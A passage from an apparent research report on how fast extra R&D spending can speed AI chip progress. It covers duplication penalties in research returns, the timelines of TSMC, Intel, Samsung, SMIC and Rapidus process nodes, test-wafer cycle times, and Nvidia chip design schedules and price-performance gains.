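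Duplicated work could grow most in chip design, because new entrants can hire designers and pay TSMC to make the chips instead of spending tens of billions of dollars on a factory. Each new company needs its own version of many of the same components and software tools. Entry is most attractive when AI spending is booming, so the share of repeated work probably rises during a surge. Still, design teams can try many arrangements of circuits and memory, so extra teams have more room to find something new than they would if they were perfecting a single process.

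The structure of the industry suggests a higher lambda for equipment and early process research than for design. The current surge is therefore likely to face a larger duplication penalty, since most of the extra research money at Nvidia, TSMC and ASML has so far gone into design.

### Kannegieter's case for a much lower value

In his review of Davidson's report, Trent Kannegieter argues that 0.7 is far too high. He points out that the model's documentation supports this value by citing a 2020 study of machine-learning research by Tamay Besiroglu. Besiroglu estimates lambda at between 0.02 and 0.13, and mentions the 0.2 from the meta-analysis as a contrast. Kannegieter concludes that anyone who trusts that study should use a much larger penalty.

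He is right that the source doesn't support 0.7, but its own estimates are hard to believe for any research field. With a lambda of 0.13, a field that lost 90% of its researchers would keep 74% of its yearly progress, and with 0.02 it would keep 95%. Estimates this low are more likely when the measure of research is poor and barely correlates with the results.

Besiroglu also co-wrote the 2024 survey by Erdil and colleagues, which gives a median of 1.41 for computer vision. The bottom of its 90% range, 0.29, is more than twice the top of his earlier estimates for machine learning. The two studies used different data and methods, and the later one depended heavily on its starting assumptions, so neither refutes the other. But their answers differ tenfold even though the fields are close and the studies share an author, so neither is a good basis for a forecast about chips.

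Kannegieter also argues, without relying on any estimate, that AI research will be especially wasteful. He expects inexperienced investors to fund hopeless projects, companies to pursue the same inventions separately, and the United States and China each to insist on having their own. One reader objected that secretive rivals and uninformed investors are normal in many industries. If so, estimates from those industries already include the losses. Kannegieter accepted that these problems are not unique to AI, but replied that they are worse in technologies that are very profitable or important to national security. The reader agreed that hype could make spending less efficient than usual, but not by enough to change the forecast much.

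Hype is the strongest part of the case because it gets worse as spending rises. Rivalry between companies exists at every level of spending and may waste a steady share of it, which would not lower lambda. A boom attracts investors who know less than those already in the field, so the wasted share grows and lambda falls. In chips, however, companies such as Nvidia pay for much of the extra research out of their own sales. They can overspend, but they are better than newcomers at recognising a hopeless chip design.

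Davidson's reply was partly about definitions. When he chose how fast research investment would grow in his model, he was often thinking about how quickly the number of people working on the problem could rise, so he left out the pay rises that come with a boom. Anyone who estimates lambda from spending includes those pay rises, and so finds a larger penalty. For example, if the true lambda is 0.7 and a doubled budget buys only 40% more research because pay goes up, progress rises by 27%. An economist looking only at the budget would report a lambda of 0.34.

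That accounts for half the gap between 0.7 and zero without any increase in duplication. It doesn't show that 0.7 is correct, and Davidson acknowledged that his penalty might still be too small. He and Kannegieter were partly discussing different quantities. Kannegieter's low values make more sense for raw spending than for real research input, but even for spending, values near 0.1 look too low.

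### A range for chip research

A lambda between 0.3 and 0.8 is defensible for real research input in the chip industry, with 0.5 as a middle value. The last column of the table gives the research return needed at each lambda to fit the 28% growth in price-performance between 2006 and 2022.

| Lambda | Yearly progress if research doubles | Yearly progress if research rises tenfold | Research return (r) that fits the history |
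|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | × 1.23 | × 2.0 | 17 |
| 0.5 | × 1.41 | × 3.2 | 10 |
| 0.8 | × 1.74 | × 6.3 | 6.5 |

The bottom of the range is somewhat above the meta-analysis's average of 0.2, because noisy data, pay rises and delays probably pull that average down. The bottom is also a little below the chess estimate, because chip companies, unlike chess programmers, hide their work from each other. The top is slightly above Davidson's 0.7, to allow for pooled research and the industry's dependence on a few shared suppliers. A value of 1 would require that a sudden surge in spending cause no extra duplication, coordination problems or weaker projects.

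The middle value of 0.5 is a judgement, not an estimate from a study of chips. It suits a spending increase of perhaps two to four times over a few years. For a tenfold increase in the same period, values from the lower half of the range are safer, because lambda falls as a field gets more crowded. Lower values are also safer for a surge that mostly pays for new companies to copy what the leaders already do.

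## How long does a new manufacturing process take, and which steps can money shorten?

Research on manufacturing makes computing cheaper only once a factory uses the results in volume. For TSMC's A14 process, that should take about six years. *TSMC to Initiate 1.4nm Process Technology R&D*, a 2022 Tom's Hardware article, reported a rumour that the team that developed N3 would start work that June on the 1.4-nanometre process that became A14. TSMC plans volume production for 2028. The underlying science is much older. Researchers first built A14's type of transistor in the 1980s.

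### From the laboratory to the factory

The table gives a rough timetable for one node. Chipmakers publish few of these dates, so all the figures except the one for trial production are estimates, chosen to fit the six years A14 is taking.

| Step | Rough duration | Timing relative to the start of volume production |
|---|---|---|
| Materials and device research | 10 to 30 years | Mostly complete 5 years before |
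| Choice of options | 2 years | 6 to 4 years before |
| Joint development with equipment makers | 5 years, or far longer for a new kind of machine | 6 to 1 years before |
| Integration on test wafers | 3 years | 4 to 1 years before |
| Yield improvement | 3 years or more | From 2 years before until well after |
| Trial production | 1 year | The last year before |
| Growth to full volume | 1 to 2 years | From the start onwards |

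Most materials and device research happens in universities and shared laboratories, where scientists test new transistor shapes, metals and chemicals. Most of these will never be used in a factory. R&D World, a magazine for industrial researchers, reports that a new material typically takes several years to get from a university paper to high-volume use, and can fail at any stage.

A chipmaker then chooses which surviving ideas to put in its next node. One recent choice is whether to deliver power from the back of the wafer, which leaves the front free for signal wires but makes the chip harder to design and manufacture. TSMC left backside power out of A14 and plans to add it a year later in A12, a variant for AI chips.

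Equipment makers have to start developing new machines before the chipmaker has settled every detail of the process, because the process depends on those machines. During integration, engineers combine all the steps on test wafers. An etching step that works on its own may damage a layer underneath, and fixing that can cause a new problem in a later step.

Chip designers can start work before the process is finished by using early versions of its design kit, a set of rules and computer models describing what the factory will be able to make. Intel released version 0.9 of the kit for its 14A process in October 2026 and expects to release version 1.0 soon, according to 凤凰网's *英特尔14A制程计划公布* (2026).

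In trial production, which the industry calls risk production, a chipmaker runs real chip designs through a process that is nearly ready. TSMC's A14 process is due to enter trial production in 2027, about a year before volume production (Chen 2026, *TSMC says A14 process on track for 2028 volume production*).

Buyers still have to wait for chips after production starts. EmbeddedRelated, a website for electronics engineers, quotes an American industry association's estimate that a wafer spends 14 to 20 weeks in the factory on an advanced process, and that packaging and testing take up to six more weeks. Perfecting the manufacture of a new chip takes around 24 weeks. When TSMC started N3 production three to four months late, SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, inferred that shipments would slip by about six months because each wafer took so long to make.

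Money helps most at this last stage, but it is capital spending rather than research spending. TSMC started N2 at two sites simultaneously and aims to have it in mass production at five facilities within the first year, a scale that Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* calls unprecedented.

Work on successive nodes also overlaps. Chip History's *Intel's R&D Pipeline* describes how Sunlin Chou, who ran Intel's process technology until 2005, organised research, choice of options, development and manufacturing as a pipeline that moved forward every 24 months. If each node takes six years, a company needs two in development at once to introduce one every three years, and three to introduce one every two years. A company can therefore pay for more frequent nodes without shortening the work on any of them, as long as each node doesn't depend too much on lessons from the one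 before.

### Thirty years from idea to product

The three most important changes in leading-edge manufacturing since 2010 all began as laboratory demonstrations in the 1980s.

| Technology | First demonstration | Volume production | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | 1986, NTT | 2018, Samsung; 2019, TSMC | 32 years |
| FinFET transistor | 1989, Hitachi | 2011–12, Intel | About 22 years |
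| Gate-all-around transistor | 1988, Toshiba | 2022, Samsung; 2025, Intel and TSMC | 34 years |

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a much shorter wavelength than the light in older machines, so it can print finer lines. But air and glass absorb it, which meant engineers had to replace lenses with mirrors in a vacuum. NTT, a Japanese telephone company, produced the first EUV images, and in 1997 chipmakers including Intel began paying American national laboratories to develop the technology. ASML delivered two research machines in 2006.

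In 2012, Intel, TSMC and Samsung promised ASML almost €1.4 billion for research over five years. Some of it was for machines to handle larger, 450-millimetre wafers, which the industry never adopted. Volume production with extreme ultraviolet lithography took another six years. ASML needed a light source of about 250 watts to process wafers at a reasonable cost, and the sources of 2012 produced only a small fraction of that. ASML bought its main light-source supplier in 2013 and reached 250 watts in 2017. The customers' money may have shortened this work, but it still took about five years.

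A FinFET is a transistor with a raised fin of silicon. The gate, which switches the current, covers three sides of the fin, so the transistor leaks less current than a flat one. Hitachi built an early version in 1989, and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, developed the modern form in the late 1990s. Intel adopted it for its 22-nanometre process, whose chips went on sale in 2012.

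In a gate-all-around transistor, the gate completely surrounds the silicon, which reduces leakage further. Samsung manufactured these first, but Tom's Hardware's *Leading-edge foundry roadmaps for TSMC, Intel and Samsung* reports that low and unpredictable yields limited the process to niche products such as cryptocurrency-mining chips. The technology became available to most buyers in 2025.

These histories exaggerate the minimum time. Flat transistors kept improving until about 2010, so chipmakers had cheaper options for much of the time before they adopted FinFETs. More money in 1995 might have produced FinFETs earlier, but few customers would have wanted them. On the other hand, the table contains only successes. Research money also went to many ideas that never reached a factory, and chipmakers trying to move faster would not know in advance which ones to skip.

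Any new manufacturing process that reaches volume production by 2036 has probably already worked in a laboratory. A surge in research spending can speed up the later steps for such a process, but one that nobody has yet demonstrated is unlikely to matter within ten years.

### The roadmaps in late 2026

The table shows current plans for volume production, with trial production marked. All dates after 2026 could slip.

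| Year | TSMC | Intel | Samsung |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | N2 | 18A | SF2 |
| 2026 | A16, around the end of the year | 18A-P (trial) | SF2P, SF2X |
| 2027 | A14 (trial) | 14A (trial, second half) | SF2Z |
| 2028 | A14, N2U | 14A | |
| 2029 | A13, A12 | 14A-E | SF1.4 |

A16 is an improved version of N2 that delivers power from the back of the chip. According to 凤凰网's *台积电公布先进工艺路线图* (2026), TSMC expects to begin volume production around the end of 2026, with the first chips on sale about a year later. This is probably why Design & Reuse's *TSMC outlines advanced process roadmap through 2029* dates A16's launch to 2027. Nvidia is reportedly the first customer, so its AI chips should use A16 before any phone does.

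Samsung's date for SF1.4 is less certain. Tom's Hardware lists it for 2027, but Herald Business, a South Korean newspaper, reported in June 2026 that Samsung was aiming for 2029. The later date is more plausible because Samsung has made better yields its priority.

TSMC promises that chips made with A14 will run up to 14% faster than those made with N2P, an improved version of N2, or use up to 23% less power, and will fit 1.28 times as much on-chip memory in the same area. 凤凰网 also reports that wafer prices may rise by up to 20% in 2027, which could cancel much of buyers' savings.

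TSMC's recent nodes have arrived about three years apart, with N3 at the end of 2022, N2 at the end of 2025 and A14 due in 2028. Hutcheson wrote in October 2025 that early process research for the 7-angstrom node was starting. If a 10-angstrom node comes first and the spacing holds, the 7-angstrom node will reach volume production around 2034. Extra research money spent in 2026 is too late to affect the main choices in A14, but it can help with integration and yield on the 10-angstrom node around 2031. Only the 7-angstrom node can benefit at every step, and it would arrive near the end of a ten-year forecast.

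### The wait for test wafers

Engineers can't know whether a complete process works until wafers have gone through it. Factories build chips one layer at a time, and each layer needs a round of coating, exposure, etching, cleaning and inspection. In 2017, Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times* reported that factories took 1 to 1.5 days per patterned layer on average, and the best took 0.8. A 28-nanometre chip had 40 to 50 such layers and took about 40 days, while a 7-nanometre chip with 80 to 85 took around twice as long.

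Other sources give longer times. EmbeddedRelated estimates one to two days per layer, probably nearer two, and cites a 2010 survey that found an average of 2.5. At two days per layer, a chip with 80 layers spends more than five months in the factory. An experiment that also needs a new mask, the template for a layer's pattern, may take another week or more.

Wafers spend most of this time queueing for machines. In the simplest queueing model, a batch that needs one hour of processing spends 1/(1 − u) hours at the machine, including the wait, where u is the share of time the machine is busy. The batch therefore spends ten hours there if the machine is busy 90% of the time, and two hours if it is busy 50% of the time. Real factories schedule work more carefully than this model assumes, but their queues also grow steeply as machines approach full use.

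A company can therefore pay for faster experiments. It can leave more machines idle, though in the example, running at 50% use instead of 90% would take 1.8 times as many machines to process the same number of wafers. It can also move research wafers to the front of the queue, which delays everyone else's. Both options cost more in a boom, when factories are full and every delayed customer wafer means lost sales. Neither can reduce the total time below the processing time.

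Hiring more staff lets a company test more fixes per round but doesn't shorten the rounds. Suppose engineers have to solve six problems in order, because each solution changes the wafer on which the next problem appears. Each round of test wafers takes four months, and each proposed fix has an independent 20% chance of working. If the engineers test three fixes per round, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. Each problem takes 2.05 rounds on average, and all six take about 49 months.

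| Fixes tested per round | Average total with four-month rounds | Average total with two-month rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 49 months | 25 months |
| 6 | 33 months | 16 months |
| 12 | 26 months | 13 months |
| 24 | 24 months | 12 months |

The first doubling of the number of fixes tested makes the work 51% faster, while the third makes it only 7% faster. Six four-month rounds take 24 months, however many fixes the engineers test. Testing eight times as many fixes saves about as much time as halving the length of a round.

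Real projects are less rigid. Engineers often test a few steps on simple wafers instead of running the whole process, and get an answer in days or weeks. They also run several chains of experiments at once. Computer simulation removes some physical rounds. SEMI, the trade association of chip equipment makers, describes software that can simulate the equivalent of thousands of wafers in days instead of months. Engineers still need measurements from real wafers to check the simulation, especially for new materials, so an AI system that planned the experiments would also have to wait for those wafers.

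### The industry's acceleration in the 1990s

Chipmakers have shortened the time between nodes before. *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm 2018) documents that they introduced a new node about every three years from the 1970s until the mid-1990s, and then every two years. Each node halved the area of a transistor while the cost of processing a given area of silicon stayed roughly constant, so the faster pace implied that the cost of a transistor would fall by 29% a year instead of 21%. After ten years, a dollar would buy 32 times as many transistors as at the start, instead of ten times as many.

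The change followed an attempt to go faster. In 1992, the American research consortium SEMATECH made shorter intervals between nodes one of its goals. Chipmakers and their suppliers also began to publish a shared roadmap, which gave dates for each new technology and identified gaps that needed more research. The 1994 edition still scheduled nodes three years apart, but the 250-nanometre node arrived a year early. The 180-nanometre node followed two years later, and the 130-nanometre node two years after that.

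In an earlier paper, *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends* (2004), Flamm doubts that the consortium deserves all the credit. Korean and Taiwanese companies were becoming serious competitors, which gave everyone a reason to hurry. Announcing new targets may also have been enough to make suppliers expect a faster pace and work to the new dates.

Money alone is a poor explanation for the two-year pace. SEMATECH started with a budget of $200 million a year, half of it from the Defense Department, and the pace continued after federal funding ended in 1996. Companies' own research budgets were far larger and were also growing, so we can't tell from this episode how much progress an extra dollar bought. It does suggest that coordination can recover time that companies lose when some suppliers are ready and have to wait for others.

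The interval between nodes became shorter, but companies could have achieved this by working on more nodes at once rather than by developing each one faster. Some of the change also came from imitation, since a company that is behind can buy machines that others have already tested. Intel's manufacturing was three years behind the leading memory makers in 1991, and it caught up by 1997 by adopting a new node every two years while they still took three.

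The date of the speedup is uncertain. Industry roadmaps first placed it in 1995 and later moved it to 1998, although Flamm finds the case for the mid-1990s persuasive. Prices are an even worse guide to the speedup. Quality-adjusted memory and processor prices fell by more than 60% a year in the late 1990s, but Flamm attributes much of the decline to temporary causes such as swings in demand and fiercer competition.

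The two-year cycle ended in 2014 with the 14-nanometre node. Intel took closer to four years to reach its next node, so the industry could not keep up the faster pace indefinitely, even with much larger research budgets than in the 1990s.

### Intel's five nodes in four years

In 2021, Intel promised five nodes in four years: Intel 7, Intel 4, Intel 3, 20A and 18A. The count was generous, because Intel 7 was a new name for an improved 10-nanometre process that was almost ready, and Intel 3 was a refinement of Intel 4. Intel cancelled 20A in 2024. It began volume production of 18A in November 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, though at first on development lines in Oregon instead of its new factory in Arizona.

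That leaves two completely new generations, Intel 4 and 18A. Even so, the gaps between Intel's new generations shrank from about five years to four and then to two. The company's first 14-nanometre chips went on sale in 2014, its first widely sold 10-nanometre chips in 2019, its first Intel 4 chips at the end of 2023 and its first 18A chips in early 2026.

Yields did not keep up, and Intel doesn't expect 18A's to reach the level of the best manufacturers until 2027. In June 2026 its finance chief, David Zinsner, admitted that 18A was late partly because Intel had tried to take too large a step (TechNews, *英特爾承認太快推 Intel 18A 超出能力範圍，但 Intel 14A 因此得益進度順利*, 2026). 18A introduced gate-all-around transistors and backside power delivery together, whereas TSMC introduced the transistors first, in N2, and left backside power delivery for A16. When engineers change two things at once, they have more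 trouble telling which one caused a defect, so a plan meant to save time can cause delays in the factory.

Intel's next node, 14A, seems to be a better example of money shortening the schedule. In July 2026, Intel moved volume production up from 2029 to 2028, a change that TechNews' *亮眼獲利提供充沛資金，英特爾提前 intel 14A 製程於 2028 年量產對抗台積電* (2026) attributes to the company's strong earnings. TrendForce, a market research firm, reports that Intel also moved trial production up by a year.

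Intel (2026) described the change more narrowly on its earnings call, saying that trial production remained on track for the second half of 2027 and that it had now decided to commit fully to volume production in 2028. If so, money probably shortened the last step, in which a company must pay for factories before it knows how many chips it will sell. Intel already had several cleanrooms that could be ready within one to two years.

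Intel's development of 14A and 18A-P builds on solutions it worked out slowly, and at great expense, for 18A. Zinsner told investors that 14A would be much easier than 18A because it uses the same basic transistor and power delivery. Intel (2026) also reported in its second-quarter results that 18A-P, an improved version of 18A, had entered trial production on the schedule it had given customers a year earlier.

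### Catching up with SMIC and Rapidus

SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has had more political support than almost any of its rivals. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review describes massive Chinese subsidies for the industry.

SMIC went from 28 to 7 nanometres in about four years, compared with about seven for TSMC. In 2017 it hired Liang Mong-song, an engineer who had led research at TSMC and worked for Samsung. It began making 14-nanometre chips in late 2019, and a small 7-nanometre-class chip for cryptocurrency mining went on sale in 2021. Unlike TSMC, SMIC knew from the start which transistor design would work and could hire people who had already built it.

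A 7-nanometre-class SMIC chip did not appear in a major Huawei phone until August 2023, five years after TSMC started volume production at 7 nanometres. A denser SMIC process appeared in another Huawei phone in late 2025, but it still packed transistors less tightly than the 5-nanometre process TSMC had introduced in 2020. Money and experienced engineers helped SMIC develop processes quickly, but it remained about five years behind TSMC in selling large numbers of chips made with them.

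One reason is that export controls keep ASML's EUV machines out of China. Without EUV, SMIC has to print the finest layers in several passes, which adds cost, creates more opportunities for defects and slows learning. An ASML manager told Semiconductor Engineering that EUV could cut at least a month from the time a 7-nanometre wafer spends in the factory. SMIC's engineers therefore wait longer for the result of each complete test, and hiring more staff can't make up for that delay.

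Rapidus, which Japanese companies founded in 2022, tried to skip the early steps by licensing a 2-nanometre process from IBM, which had demonstrated a test chip in 2021. Rapidus sent engineers to IBM's laboratory in New York State to learn the process. By 2025 the Japanese government had committed about ¥1.7 trillion to the company. Rapidus began building its factory in September 2023 and started up the pilot line in April 2025.

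Rapidus saved years of work on materials and transistor design by buying IBM's research, and money also sped up construction. To get from a working transistor to a profitable factory, it still has to integrate the process and improve yields. It plans mass production for 2027, five years after it was founded and about two years after TSMC started N2. Tom's Hardware notes that Rapidus has yet to prove itself as a leading-edge manufacturer.

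Rapidus aims to complete a 2-nanometre wafer in 50 days instead of the usual 120, and urgent ones in 15 (van Gerven 2025, *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm*). It plans to process every wafer individually. Many factories put dozens of wafers into some machines together, so early arrivals wait for the rest of the batch. Processing wafers one at a time avoids that wait but usually requires more machines for the same output.

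If Rapidus succeeds, it will learn from each test sooner. When each round of tests depends on the last, and measurement and planning add two weeks per round, a factory can complete fewer than three rounds a year if wafers take 120 days, nearly six if they take 50, and more than twelve if they take 15. Rapidus's times are still targets, and short queues are easy to achieve on a nearly empty pilot line but will be harder to maintain when customers fill the factory.

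### More experiments at Lam Research

Lam Research, an American company whose machines deposit and etch thin layers on wafers, plans to spend more than $3 billion over five years on its laboratories for process research, according to Evertiq's *Lam Research to invest more than $3 billion in global R&D lab* (2026). The laboratories currently support over a million experiments a year, and Lam plans to increase the number they can run by more than 50%.

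Some of the added capacity will arrive slowly. In August 2026 Lam broke ground on a $620 million laboratory in Tualatin, Oregon. OPB's *Company that makes equipment for computer chip manufacturing commits $1.5B in Tualatin* (2026) reports that the project is part of $1.5 billion the company will spend on laboratories in the area over about 15 years.

At a lambda of 0.5, 50% more of every research input would raise yearly progress by 22%. Laboratories are only one input, so the gain will be smaller unless Lam also finds enough engineers and worthwhile experiments. In the example with six problems, testing nine fixes per round instead of six shortens the total from 33 months to 28.

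Lam has also reported shortening process development by a factor of up to 2.5 in recent projects with customers, which it credits to a network of laboratories working around the clock across time zones. That is a best case from a company selling its services, and it probably applies to individual steps, such as etching one layer, that can be tested without a complete wafer. But if Lam can repeat the result, shorter rounds of experiments could save more time than the extra capacity. The customer would then have to test the improved step in its full process and wait months for those wafers.

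## How long does a new chip design take, and what can it gain without a new process?

Designing a leading AI chip and getting it into volume production takes a little over three years, about half as long as developing a new manufacturing process. A new design can bring large gains even when the process barely changes. TSMC makes Nvidia's H100 and Blackwell chips on versions of the same 5-nanometre process, but according to Epoch AI's figures, the first Blackwell model, the GB200, performs 76% more computation per dollar than the H100.

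### From first plans to volume shipment

*Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, gives about 18 months as the typical time from the start of logic design to bring-up, when engineers get the first chips running. The table gives rough estimates of how long each step takes within those 18 months, as well as the steps before and after them.

| Step | What engineers do | Duration |
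|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Decide what the chip will compute, how much memory it needs and which process to use | 1 year |
| Logic design and verification | Write the circuits as code and test them in simulation | 9 months |
| Physical layout, ending in tape-out | Place and connect the transistors, then check the result | 3 to 4 months |
| First silicon | Make the first wafers, then package and test the chips | 5 to 6 months |
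| Corrections and samples | Find faults, change the design if necessary and let customers test it | 6 months |
| Growth to full volume | Increase production | 3 to 6 months |

The schedule of Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation, fits the later steps. TweakTown's *NVIDIA confirms next-gen Rubin AI GPUs with HBM4 are in the fab* reports that all six chips of the Rubin platform had reached TSMC's factories by Nvidia's August 2025 earnings call. Customers received the first samples in late February 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Production shipments began that August (Nvidia 2026, *Q2 2027 Earnings Call*), at least a year after tape-out. In the quarter to October, systems with Rubin chips brought in $20 billion, about a sixth of Nvidia's revenue (Shilov 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*).

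Estimates of design costs vary with what they include. International Business Strategies, a consultancy, has put the cost of designing one complex chip, including software, at roughly $540 million for a 5-nanometre process and $725 million for a 2-nanometre one. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2024 that developing Blackwell had cost about $10 billion, but that paid for a whole platform of chips and networking equipment.

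Verification takes so much effort because engineers can't test every state a chip could be in. A circuit with just 100 one-bit storage cells has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10³⁰, and an AI chip has billions of cells. Engineers choose the tests most likely to expose faults and run them in simulation, which is far slower than the finished chip. Corrections can also create more work. For example, after fixing a timing error in the layout, engineers have to check the wiring again and confirm that the layout still follows the factory's design rules.

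A fault found in simulation may take days to fix, but one that first appears in a manufactured chip can take about half a year, because the company has to make, package and test new wafers. Companies often hold back some wafers on which the transistors are complete but the wiring is not. If changing only the wiring fixes the fault, they can finish these wafers with the new wiring and save much of that time.

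Repeat tape-outs are common. In a 2024 Wilson Research Group survey for Siemens, only 14% of custom chip projects succeeded with their first silicon. The survey covered many kinds of chips and companies, so Nvidia's rate may be much better. Even so, Nvidia had to change one of Blackwell's masks in 2024 because a design flaw was reducing yield.

A platform that needs several new chips is riskier still. If each of six chips has a 70% chance of needing no repeat, the chance that all six avoid one is 0.7⁶, or 12%. Companies therefore leave time for corrections, and Rubin's year between tape-out and production was long enough for at least one.

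More money can reduce this risk. Engineers can run many simulations at once, so extra staff and computers find faults sooner. If better verification raises the chance of avoiding a six-month repeat from 40% to 60%, it saves 1.2 months on average, though it can't shorten the wait for first silicon.

### How the choice of process changes the schedule

*Supply Chain Aware Computer Architecture* (Ning, Tziantzioulis and Wentzlaff, 2023) models how long it takes to turn a completed logic design into packaged chips. The model adds up the time for layout, manufacturing and packaging, and treats the earlier design work as a fixed period. Layout takes longer when a chip has more unique transistors, because engineers can lay out a repeated block once and copy it. It also takes longer on newer processes, which have more and stricter design rules.

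One of the model's examples resembles AMD's Zen 2 processor, which consists of chiplets, separate pieces of silicon that share a package. Laying out the computing chiplet takes 3.6 weeks on a 14-nanometre process and 10.4 weeks on a 7-nanometre one. The chiplet that handles communication takes 4.0 and 11.5 weeks, respectively. A team that lays out one after the other needs 21.9 weeks if both use the newer process, but 14.4 weeks if the communication chiplet stays on the older one.

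Chiplets also let factories make the parts of a processor at the same time, but packaging can't start until the last part arrives. The delay is greatest when the package needs an interposer, a piece of silicon that connects the chiplets. In the model, making 100 million processors takes 51 weeks with 65-nanometre interposers. Switching the interposers to a 40-nanometre process adds $77 million to the cost but cuts the time to 45 weeks, because factories can make more of those wafers. Most AI chips sit on an interposer or something similar, so a shortage of this fairly simple part can delay production of the most advanced chips.

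An older process can deliver chips sooner than the newest one. In the model, a 28-nanometre process would be the quickest way to make 10 million copies of a phone processor with 4.3 billion transistors. A 250-nanometre process would take longer because each wafer would hold only 43 chips, about half of them faulty, while a 5-nanometre process would need more time for layout and factories could make fewer wafers a month. The 28-nanometre version would be larger and use more power than one made on a newer process, so a company that chose it to get chips sooner would give up performance.

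Ning and colleagues warn that people can use the model only to compare designs, not to check its absolute times, because chip companies keep so much information secret. The main results also assume no queue at the factory, which is unrealistic in a boom.

The model shows why hiring more engineers shortens only part of the schedule. Suppose a 5-nanometre chip needs 12 weeks of layout, 20 weeks of manufacturing and six weeks of packaging. Doubling the number of layout engineers would at best halve the layout time, reducing the total from 38 weeks to 32.

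### A new chip every year

Nvidia plans to release new AI chips every year, although each design takes about three years. It works on several designs at once, as chipmakers do when developing new nodes. In the simplified example below, each project takes exactly three years, and a new one starts every January.

| Year | Chip A | Chip B | Chip C | Chip D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Architecture | | | |
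| 2025 | Logic and layout | Architecture | | |
| 2026 | Silicon and corrections | Logic and layout | Architecture | |
| 2027 | On sale | Silicon and corrections | Logic and layout | Architecture |
| 2028 | | On sale | Silicon and corrections | Logic and layout |
| 2029 | | | On sale | Silicon and corrections |
| 2030 | | | | On sale |

From 2026, the company has three projects under way and finishes one each year. If its budget doubled in January 2027, the money would come too late for chip B's design, though it could speed up testing. Chip C could get more verification and perhaps some extra features. Only chip D would benefit at every step, and it wouldn't reach buyers until 2030.

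More frequent releases also give buyers a one-time performance gain, because the chips they buy use newer designs. Suppose the best available design improves by 40% a year. If a company releases a chip every three years, its latest product is on average a year and a half old. With yearly releases, the average age is six months. Buyers then get designs that are a year newer on average and perform 40% better, but performance still grows at 40% a year.

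Teams on overlapping projects can't learn much from one another's silicon either. In the example, engineers choose chip C's architecture in the same year the first chip A wafers come back. A mistake in A that shows up only in customers' data centres may therefore recur in B and C.

Nvidia releases chips every year but introduces a new architecture about every two years, with Hopper (the H100's generation) in 2022, Blackwell in 2024 and Rubin in 2026. Some releases build on existing designs. The GB300 was an improved GB200, and Rubin Ultra is a larger version of Rubin. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Confirms Vera Rubin Launch In Q3 With Volume Ramp by Q4* gives 2027 for Rubin Ultra and 2028 for Feynman, the next architecture.

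Rubin itself arrived on time. In 2025 Huang promised it for about the third quarter of 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia hints at early Vera Rubin launch*), and production shipments started that quarter.

Rubin Ultra looks less certain. Nvidia planned to put four large pieces of silicon in each package, but reportedly dropped that version over manufacturing concerns (Shilov 2026, *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design*). The remaining version has two pieces and about half the performance. This doesn't necessarily make it worse value, since a customer can buy two, but communication between packages is slower than within one.

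SemiAnalysis also reported in July that Kyber, a server cabinet for 144 Rubin Ultra chips, would arrive more than a year late, in 2028 (The News International 2026, *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028*). The obstacle was a circuit board that, according to 龙's *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料*, has 78 layers and replaces more than 20,000 cables. The same article says Nvidia abandoned a substitute made from two ordinary cabinets because cloud companies objected to its odd design and the work of maintaining it.

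Nvidia denied the delay (Li 2026, *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline*) and repeated in November that its roadmap was on track. Both accounts will be hard to check before 2027. If SemiAnalysis is right, the trouble with the yearly schedule has come from packaging and circuit boards rather than from the design of the chip's circuits.

### Gains from design and gains from process

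Epoch AI's price-performance figures make it possible to compare recent chips that did and did not use a new process.

| Change | Process | Gain in price-performance | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 to H100 | 7 to 5 nanometres | 27% at early 2023 prices | Denser process, faster matrix units |
| H100 to GB200 | Nearly the same | 76% at late 2025 prices | Two pieces of silicon per package, at a lower price for each |
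| GB200 to GB300 | The same | 32% | More 4-bit arithmetic |

The new process brought the smallest gain, partly because of how Nvidia priced the H100 during a shortage. At 2025 prices, the H100's advantage over the A100 is about 54%. From the H100 to the GB300, price-performance rose 2.33-fold in a little under three years, or close to 40% a year, without a new process generation. Not all of that gain came from better circuits.

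Nvidia's specifications give the GB200 about 2.5 times the H100's speed at 8-bit arithmetic. The GB200 contains two pieces of silicon, each about the size of the H100's single one, so each piece is only about 26% faster. Each also has 30% more transistors, so the speed per transistor hardly changed. The rest of the gain in price-performance came from a lower price for each piece of silicon. Epoch AI's figures imply that a GB200 costs about 44% more than an H100, which is 28% less per piece. Better yields and Nvidia's choice of margin may explain this reduction.

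**Number formats** have contributed more than these figures suggest, because Epoch AI's measure doesn't count gains from shorter numbers alone. The GB200 performs about five times as many 4-bit operations per second as the H100 performs 8-bit ones, and half of that increase comes from halving the length of the numbers. Designers can't repeat this for long, because a 4-bit number can take only 16 values, a 2-bit number four and a 1-bit number two. Even if AI developers learn to use 2-bit numbers for most work, designers will gain only one more doubling.

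**Matrix units**, the circuits for multiplying matrices, were an even clearer one-time gain. Nvidia added them to the V100 in 2017, which raised peak speed at 16-bit arithmetic to almost six times that of the previous year's P100. The manufacturing process had only changed from 16 to 12 nanometres, and *Defying Moore* treats wafers from the two processes as equally expensive. Every leading AI chip now has matrix units, so designers can still improve them but can't repeat the gain from adding them.

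**Memory bandwidth**, the rate at which data reaches the processor, doesn't appear in FLOP per dollar at all, although it often decides how fast a program runs. *Defying Moore* estimates the effect of a new process with the equation

speedup = 1 / (b/s_b + c/s_c + l/s_l)

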